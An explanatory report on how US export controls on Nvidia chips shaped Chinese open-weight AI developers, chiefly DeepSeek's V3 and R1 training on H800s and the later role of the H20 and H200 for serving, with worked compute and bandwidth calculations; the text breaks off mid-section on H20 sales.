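# How US chip export controls affected Chinese developers of open-weight AI models

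## What the rules restricted and what AI developers use chips for

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to build and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, sets technical limits, and anyone shipping a chip above those limits to China needs a licence. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, an American company whose graphics processors became the standard hardware for AI.

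The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military reasons for the controls, citing weapons design, surveillance and military decision-making. The rule sets a presumption of denial for most licence applications. It does not single out commercial AI companies, but its limits cover every buyer in China, including companies that train chatbots, which want the same chips as weapons laboratories.

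Chinese companies nevertheless released many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download. How much the restrictions hindered them depends partly on which chips they could buy and when. It also depends on what they wanted the chips for, because the rules limited only some properties of a chip.

### Five developers of open-weight models

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Few developers also publish their training data and code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open-source". Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model without using the developer's app.

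Five Chinese developers matter most here:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi models, whose strengths are coding and the use of software tools.
- Z.ai, a start-up formerly called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.
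- MiniMax, another start-up, releases models under its own name.

In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Alibaba owns a large cloud business and can maintain models in many sizes, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less compute (computing power) and each concentrate on a single flagship model.

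Meinhardt and colleagues also connect the chip shortage to a design that many Chinese developers favour, the mixture of experts. Such a model uses only a small part of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process each piece of text, which reduces computation. The connection is plausible, but the design alone is weak evidence of a shortage, because the French company Mistral used it before DeepSeek made it famous, and a cheaper model also appeals to companies with plenty of chips.

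When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside companies can host the model on their own chips, including chips that the export controls bar from sale to China. The developer still has to train the model, and it needs its own chips if it wants to sell access.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost at

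operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each training token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. This would take roughly 39 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

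A model of this kind does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model and the data among thousands. The chips must continually exchange intermediate results and weight adjustments over links called the interconnect. When these links are slow, processors sit idle, so pretraining needs fast links as well as fast arithmetic.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Adjusting the weights places similar demands on a chip to pretraining. Producing the rollouts is ordinary text generation, like answering a user, and can take up much of the total time.

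Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. It has two phases that strain different parts of the chip. To estimate the difference, suppose a user sends a 10,000-token prompt to a model with 70 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. Each parameter is stored in one byte, so the weights occupy 70 gigabytes.

The model can process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this step runs. At two operations per parameter per token, it takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 0.7 seconds on an H100 at its peak 8-bit speed.

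The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. The arithmetic for one token would take the H100 only 0.07 milliseconds, but for every token the chip must also fetch the weights from its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching the 70 gigabytes of weights takes 21 milliseconds. One user can therefore get at most about 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle nearly all of that time.

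Operators use the idle capacity by batching, so that one pass over the weights produces a token for each of many users. The chip also has to store a record of each conversation in progress, called the key-value cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Memory size therefore limits how many users a chip can serve at once, and memory bandwidth limits how quickly they get their answers.

### Total processing performance

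The main measure of speed in the US rules is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on a datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that handles several sizes is rated by its highest result.

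The speeds advertised in Nvidia's datasheets often assume sparsity, a feature that lets its chips skip some calculations when a model contains zeros in a suitable pattern. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity, which for the H100 is half the listed figure, according to a footnote in its datasheet (Nvidia, 2024).

The calculations are then short:

- **A100:** Nvidia (2021) lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same result.
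- **H100:** Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
- **H20:** The commonly reported speed is 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, and 296 × 8 = 2,368.

The H100 has about 3.2 times the TPP of the A100 and 6.7 times that of the H20. The 39-day pretraining run above would take nearly nine months on the same number of H20s if they ran at the same share of their peak speed. TPP is a fair guide to how fast a chip can pretrain a model or read prompts, but a poor guide to text generation because it doesn't account for memory or the links between chips.

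### The October 2022 rule and the H800

BIS first restricted individual products, sending notices in late August 2022 that limited exports by Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia's notice covered the A100 and the H100, which was about to go on sale. A general rule followed on 7 October, and its chip control, which applied only to China, took effect two weeks later, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

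The rule restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a speed measure almost identical to TPP and could move data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 was slightly over both limits. Its TPP was 4,992, and it could move 664 gigabytes per second, with 600 through its links to other AI chips and 64 through its ordinary connection to the rest of the server.

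The rule covered only chips that reached both a limit on processing speed and a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Large training runs need many chips working as one machine, so a fast processor with slow links should be less useful for them, and exempting such processors avoids restricting ordinary commerce. But a manufacturer could escape the rule by lowering either number. Nvidia would have had to give up about 70% of the H100's processing speed to get under the first limit, but only had to slow the links to get under the second.

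Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with slower links to other chips. The A800, which appeared in November 2022, had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. The H800 followed in March 2023, also with 400, compared with 900 for the H100. The rule counted all of a chip's connections except those to its memory, so it also counted the H800's connection to the rest of the server. If that connection matched the H100's 128 gigabytes per second, the H800's total was 528, which was still legal.

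Nvidia did not reduce the chip's arithmetic speed. From March 2023, a Chinese company could therefore lawfully buy a chip with more than three times the TPP of the A100, even though the rule blocked sales of the A100 itself. The slower links delay traffic among the eight chips in a typical server, but software can hide part of the delay by overlapping communication with calculation. Nvidia also did not slow the connections between servers.

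### The October 2023 rule and the H20

Within a year, BIS concluded that some chips outside the 2022 rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule dropped the interconnect test, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. Processing speed alone could now bring a chip under control, and the H800, at 15,832, was far above the threshold.

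BIS also added a measure called performance density: TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processor silicon. (Only silicon from modern manufacturing processes counts.) The thresholds for data-centre chips were:

| Tier | A chip falls in it if | Consequence for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is 4,800 or more, **or** TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more | Licence required, presumption of denial |
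| Lower | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density is 1.6 to 5.92, **or** TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS and ship if BIS raises no objection within 25 days |

The density criterion prevents manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut the H100 design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and a customer could buy four to match the TPP of one H100. Density is TPP divided by silicon area, which for the H100 is about 814 square millimetres, giving a density of about 19. Each quarter would have the same density, so the upper tier would still cover it.

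A chip with a useful TPP can stay outside both tiers only if it is large relative to its processing power. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its die is about the size of the H100's, which gives it a performance density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which it would have fallen into that tier anyway. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence or notification.

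The new thresholds did not limit memory or the links between chips, and Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of both. The H20 is commonly reported to have 96 gigabytes of memory, 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the same 900 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth as the H100. In the serving example above, an H20 would take 4.7 seconds to process the prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for an H100, but it would then generate the answer slightly faster, at up to 57 tokens per second compared with 48.

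That advantage shrinks as a chip serves more users at once. In the same simplified example, arithmetic speed becomes the H20's limit once about 37 users share a pass over the weights, and the H100's at about 295. Real systems seldom get near 295 users on a single chip because the conversations' caches fill the memory first. The 70-gigabyte model leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 26 on an H20. The H20 therefore compares well with the H100 when conversations are long and batches are small. It compares badly when an operator can batch many short requests, and it is a poor chip for pretraining.

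In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operated. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The presumption of denial now applied to 22 arms-embargoed countries plus Macau, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS did no more than ask for comments on companies that rent out computing power.

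### The chips compared

The figures below for the A100, H100 and H200 come from Nvidia's published specifications for the versions used in its standard servers. Those for the H800, H20 and B200 are the commonly reported ones. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Lawful sale to China |
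|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Without a licence until late August 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Never without a licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Without a licence from March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Without a licence from launch in early 2024 to April 2025; with one from August 2025 |
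| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Only with a licence, which BIS has considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 180 GB | about 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | Never without a licence |

The rule restricting H800 exports was to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied it to the company's most powerful data-centre chips, including the H800, from 23 October.

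These dates apply to sales, so the owner of a chip that reached China lawfully could keep using it. An H800 from the summer of 2023 was still available for training years later. Buyers who expect a ban also have good reason to order early. BIS defended the short notice it gave in 2022 by saying that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

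### Rule changes to November 2026

The entries on the AI Diffusion Rule and remote access are based on *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

- **August 2022:** The US government notifies Nvidia and AMD of limits on exports of their fastest AI chips.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues the first general rule, with its combined limits on speed and interconnect.
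- **17 October 2023:** BIS replaces those limits with thresholds for TPP and performance density.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory sold separately from finished AI chips.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS publishes its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), aimed at chip manufacturing and packaging.
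- **April 2025:** The US government tells Nvidia that the H20 now needs a licence.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **August 2025:** BIS begins to license sales of the H20.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens the H200 to case-by-case licensing.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

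## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: training on the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. In July 2024, five months before V3 came out, a reporter from Waves, part of the Chinese business news group 36Kr, asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether the company planned to raise money. Liang replied that money had "never been the problem" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* (2024). In a separate translation, MR Online's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), he blames an "embargo on high-end chips".

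At the time, High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, funded DeepSeek from its profits. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek first took outside investment in 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026).

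In the 2024 interview, Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to less efficient model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. Neither gap comes from the chips, but both make a chip shortage more damaging. He also said that any employee with an idea could use the training clusters without approval, which suggests that DeepSeek wasn't rationing its hardware. That is consistent with the complaint about chips if DeepSeek had enough for its small staff's experiments but too few for a much larger model.

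### The V3 training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, and the whole process took 2.788 million chip-hours:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
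|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Spread over 2,048 chips, the pretraining hours come to about 54 days. The rule of thumb for pretraining gives the amount of calculation:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

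The 2.664 million chip-hours are 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. That is roughly 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion, assuming that the H800 matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and that all the reported hours went into the run. The rule of thumb also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another.

DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of thumb. They measured 385 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak, and a throughput of 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the technical report.

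All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement cannot prove that the run happened as described. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* cannot prove it either, because it calculates its figure of 2.66 million hours from DeepSeek's own inputs. But DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips, because a cluster of this size could do the work in the stated time at ordinary efficiency.

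The 39% figure slightly overstates how efficiently the run used its chips. V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak speed is twice the one used to calculate that figure. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the chips reached only about 20%.

The H800's arithmetic speed made the schedule possible. Pretraining would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s running at the same share of their peak 16-bit speed. High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, and Nvidia could sell H800s to China without a licence for about five more months.

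### Keeping the chips busy

Nvidia slowed the NVLink connections between the eight chips in a server. The H800's NVLink bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second combines both directions, so a chip can send 200, or about 160 in practice. Traffic between servers runs over a separate network, InfiniBand. DeepSeek gave every chip its own network adapter, which can send 50 gigabytes per second, or about 40 in practice. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 also has weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not for language models.

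A mixture-of-experts model puts a heavy load on these links. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, from which a router picks eight for each token, plus one further expert that handles every token. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts across 64 chips in eight servers, so in each of these layers a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. According to the technical report, this communication took about as long as the calculation. If calculation had stopped during every transfer, pretraining would have taken roughly twice as long.

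DeepSeek's engineers first divided the model in a way that limited traffic over NVLink. A common method, tensor parallelism, splits each large multiplication among several chips, which must then combine their partial results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues avoided it in training because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. Instead, they divided the layers into 16 consecutive groups, each on its own set of chips, and distributed the experts separately. To fit the model without tensor parallelism, they had to save memory, for example by recalculating some intermediate results rather than storing them.

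DeepSeek also restricted the router so that each token could use experts in at most four servers. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could sit in eight different servers, and its data would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. With it, the data cross at most four times, once for each server, and NVLink then passes copies to the right chips inside the server. If each crossing takes the same time, the limit halves the maximum transfer time, but the router sometimes has to skip an expert it would otherwise have chosen.

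Moving the data takes processing power. Each H800 has 132 small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them (about 15%) for communication, which left them unavailable for the model's own arithmetic. They sent data over InfiniBand, forwarded arriving data over NVLink and received the results. DeepSeek's programmers wrote some of the communication code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so that the traffic would disturb the other processors less.

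DeepSeek scheduled the remaining communication to take place while the chips were calculating. It wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that pairs the forward pass (the prediction step) of one small batch with the backward pass (which calculates the weight adjustments) of another, so the chip works on one batch while the other's data are in transit.

DualPipe also feeds batches in from both ends of the 16 groups of layers, which shortens the periods when some groups are idle. This requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds of this kind of idle time.

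### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers had trained with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits doubles the chip's theoretical speed, and it also halves the amount of data each token sends to its experts. (The results still came back as 16-bit numbers.)

Accuracy is hard to maintain with eight-bit numbers because they can represent at most 256 different values. Software has to scale each group of numbers to fit the available range, and one unusually large number pushes all the others in its group towards zero. DeepSeek reduced this effect by scaling small groups separately, using groups of 128 numbers for the model's intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for its weights.

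The chip itself was a second source of error. To multiply matrices, a chip adds up long series of products, and the H800's 8-bit circuits kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the total to other circuits after every 128 products and continued the addition there in 32 bits. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, at higher precision. The engineers tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of its value in 16-bit runs.

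### How much of this the H800 forced

Avoiding tensor parallelism follows most directly from the export controls, since Zhao and colleagues say they did this because NVLink bandwidth was limited. The restricted router, the reserved processors and DualPipe are less clearly a result of the controls, because they deal mostly with traffic between servers, and the H800 had the same connection to InfiniBand as an unrestricted chip could have had. A developer spreading the same experts across H100 servers with the same network would have faced much the same bottleneck.

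The technical report suggests that NVLink, though slower on the H800, had spare capacity for this part of the traffic. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink carried 160 gigabytes per second, 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50. A token could therefore use an average of 3.2 experts in each server before NVLink became the slower step, or about 13 experts across four servers, compared with the eight that V3 uses.

The H800 also did not create the need to train with 8-bit numbers or to work around low-precision addition. Zhao and colleagues describe the low precision as a weakness of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time.

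DeepSeek had also settled on the model's basic design before V3. Its predecessor, V2, was already a mixture of experts, and the saving in computation is large:

| Model | Parameters | Operations per token in training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion, 21 billion active | 155 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 250 billion |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion, all active | 394 billion |
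| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion, all active | 2,448 billion |

V2 also introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the key-value cache. With this method, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Any company that serves long conversations would want a smaller cache. Liang said in the 2024 interview that the idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention designs had evolved, and that a team then spent months making it work.

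V2 came out in May 2024, though, well after the controls began, so the shortage may still have influenced it. Liang said DeepSeek was interested in new designs because it needed to get stronger models out of limited resources. The shortage probably made efficiency more urgent, but a start-up with a fixed budget would have had good reason to pursue it anyway.

DeepSeek has not published a comparable run on H100s, so it is hard to say how much the slower links lengthened training. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes nearly all the communication between chips as overlapping with computation, which suggests that the delay was modest. The greater burden probably fell on the engineers who had to write and tune the software.

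The number of chips seems to have mattered more than the links between them. DeepSeek's network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues. This is the most direct statement from DeepSeek's engineers that the rules limited their training. A full network running at the same efficiency could have repeated V3's pretraining in about a week, or done eight times as much computation in the same 54 days. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the company would have bought that many chips without the rules.

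Zhao and colleagues also describe the cost of hardware as a significant barrier for smaller teams. They list Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta as companies with clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are Chinese and faced the same American rules as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's small cluster partly reflects the size of the company, despite what Liang said about money.

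### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The total of $5.576 million is for 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The technical report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data, so DeepSeek did not present it as the full cost of developing V3.

V3's reported training cost also excludes staff. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, according to Patel and colleagues. The cost of developing an early R1-series model is excluded too, although DeepSeek trained V3 on that model's outputs to improve its reasoning. V3's 5,000 GPU hours of post-training cover the use of those outputs but not the development of the model that produced them.

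Many readers nevertheless took the figure for the full cost of the model. In an introduction to its translation of Liang's interview, The China Academy wrote that China had built one of the world's finest models "with just $6 million" and contrasted this with the billions that Meta, Google and Microsoft had spent. This compared the rent for one successful run with the companies' entire investment. Patel and colleagues likened this mistake to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product.

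The figure is also of little use for judging the effect of the export controls. Scarce chips should be expensive, but DeepSeek used an assumed rental price and did not report what it paid for its H800s. The number of chip-hours is more useful.

### R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, the version before fine-tuning, to work through problems at length before answering. It released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that did not state how much compute the extra training took. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left out the figure deliberately because it would show that the company had more chips than it had disclosed.

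The numbers came out later in 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800s:

| Work | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, about 198 hours on 512 chips | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
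| R1, about 80 hours on 512 chips | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. The R1-Zero and R1 runs together occupied a quarter of the V3 cluster for less than 12 days. The total is 5.5% of the GPU hours used to pretrain V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the cost is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The total also excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s.

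For this modest outlay DeepSeek got close to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in September 2024. R1 solved 65.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 63.4% for o1. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. (DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports.)

The training method helped to keep the cost down. For each question the model generates a group of answers. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses their scores, called rewards, to calculate how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

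advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

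Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, normally needs a second model, often about as large as the one being trained, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO omits this second model, which saves memory and computation. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. DeepSeek preferred GRPO for large models "with constrained resources".

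The 512 chips also did several jobs in turn. They generated answers, ran the models that help score them, and then adjusted the weights. After each phase the software moved the models it no longer needed out of the chips' memory, so DeepSeek did not need a separate set of chips for generating answers.

Generating long answers is nevertheless the part of reinforcement learning where slow links do the most harm, because each new token has to wait for the one before it. Zhao and colleagues estimated the limit for V3, which has the same design as R1. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts, and its data consist of about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

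32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes

InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes per second, takes 121 microseconds to carry this data. Each of the 61 layers needs this transfer twice, once for each of two alternating batches, so a new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each answer to about 67 tokens per second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips by links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same calculation gives it a theoretical ceiling of about 1,200 tokens per second, which DeepSeek has not tested.

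DeepSeek could not lawfully buy Blackwell systems for use in China. Its handicap was the lack of these next-generation chips rather than the H800's slower NVLink, because the H800 had the same InfiniBand connection as the H100. R1's reinforcement learning stage was short enough for DeepSeek to manage without the newer chips.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

R1's release started a debate about whether the export controls were working, and much of it was about how many chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek's papers describe the clusters it used for particular runs but don't give the company's total number of chips.

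On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. They believed about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, and that the company had ordered many more H20s. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

The total number of chips overstates the fleet's computing power, as Patel and colleagues warned. If the remaining 30,000 were H20s, whose total processing performance is less than a sixth of the H100's, the whole fleet would match about 24,500 H100s. Patel and colleagues also thought the chips were in several places and that DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, which used some for trading.

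DeepSeek's own account suggests a smaller fleet. The V3 cluster and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s would together be equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. This is a minimum, because DeepSeek never said they were all the chips it had. The two accounts are partly compatible, because AI companies normally own many more chips than they use in one training run. They also need chips for experiments and for serving users. V3's 2,048 H800s could have been a fifth of DeepSeek's supply of that chip.

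Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the size of their cluster is harder to reconcile with the larger estimate. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, regulation alone would not have limited its training network to a tenth of that number. The other chips might have been in distant data centres or in use for other work, or the estimate might be too high.

The H100s are the most doubtful part, because Nvidia could never sell them to China without a licence. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Under either account, DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on the 2,048 H800s it reported.

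## The H20 and H200: chips for serving users, banned and then permitted

DeepSeek pretrained V3 in under two months, but a developer needs chips to answer users for as long as people use its models. From early 2024, the H20 was the main Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy for this work. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed but generates text about as fast. The US government banned H20 sales in 2025 and then permitted them again, and in 2026 it made the much stronger H200 eligible for export licenses. By then, the Chinese government was also limiting purchases.

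### Why a slow chip can generate text quickly

The earlier serving example counted only the time a chip takes to read the model's weights. For each new token the chip also has to read every user's key-value cache, so as long as memory bandwidth is the limit:

time per token ≈ (weights + all users' caches) ÷ memory bandwidth

In that example the weights occupied 70 gigabytes. Suppose each token adds 330 kilobytes to the cache, which is typical for a model of that size. A 10,000-token conversation then occupies 3.3 gigabytes. An H100 has 10 gigabytes left after storing the weights, so it can hold three such conversations. At each step it reads 79.9 gigabytes in 23.9 milliseconds and produces three tokens, one for each conversation, or about 126 tokens per second in total.

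An H20 has 26 gigabytes of memory left, enough for seven conversations. To produce one token for each conversation, it reads 93.1 gigabytes in 23.3 milliseconds, or about 300 tokens per second in total. The arithmetic for those seven tokens takes only about 3 milliseconds, so the chip's slow processor hardly matters.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one chip to read a 10,000-token prompt | 4.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
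| Conversations that fit on one chip | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Tokens generated per second, one chip | 300 | 126 | 724 |
| Tokens generated per second, eight chips sharing the model | 8,800 | 7,200 | 10,900 |

These figures are theoretical maximums that ignore delays on the links between chips. Most of the H20's lead over a single H100 comes from the memory it has left after storing the model's weights. Operators usually split a model across several chips, which share one copy of the weights, and in an eight-chip server the lead shrinks to about a fifth.

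Compared with the H100, the H20 loses far more time reading prompts than it saves generating answers. Eight H20s need 0.59 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt, while eight H100s need 0.09. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes up another 0.11 seconds of the H20 server's time and 0.14 seconds of the H100 server's, so the H100 server can handle about three times as many of these requests. The gap narrows as answers get longer, and operators can narrow it further by caching prompts that users send repeatedly or by reading prompts on other chips.

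The H20 suits reasoning models such as R1 because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. Eight H20s also have enough memory to hold R1, which occupies 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. They have 768 gigabytes in total, while eight H100s have 640.

R1's mixture-of-experts design saves less memory traffic than its 37 billion active parameters suggest. For a single user the chips read about 37 gigabytes per token, but different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router chose eight of the 256 experts at random, a batch of 128 users would need about 98% of the experts in each layer, and the chips would have to read nearly the whole model. The operator gets 128 tokens for that effort, so the cost per token is still low, but only a service with plenty of memory and plenty of users can work this way. (R1's compressed cache pulls in the other direction, because using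 it takes extra arithmetic, of which the H20 has little.)

### The rush for H20s after R1

R1's popularity created demand for serving chips well beyond DeepSeek, because other companies could host the model too. Nvidia must have sold at least $4 billion of H20s in the quarter that began a week after R1's release, because in August 2025 it reported that H20 revenue had fallen by that amount in the following quarter. At an assumed price of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, this is roughly 270,000 to 330,000 H20s. Nvidia had only about ten weeks to sell them before the US government intervened.

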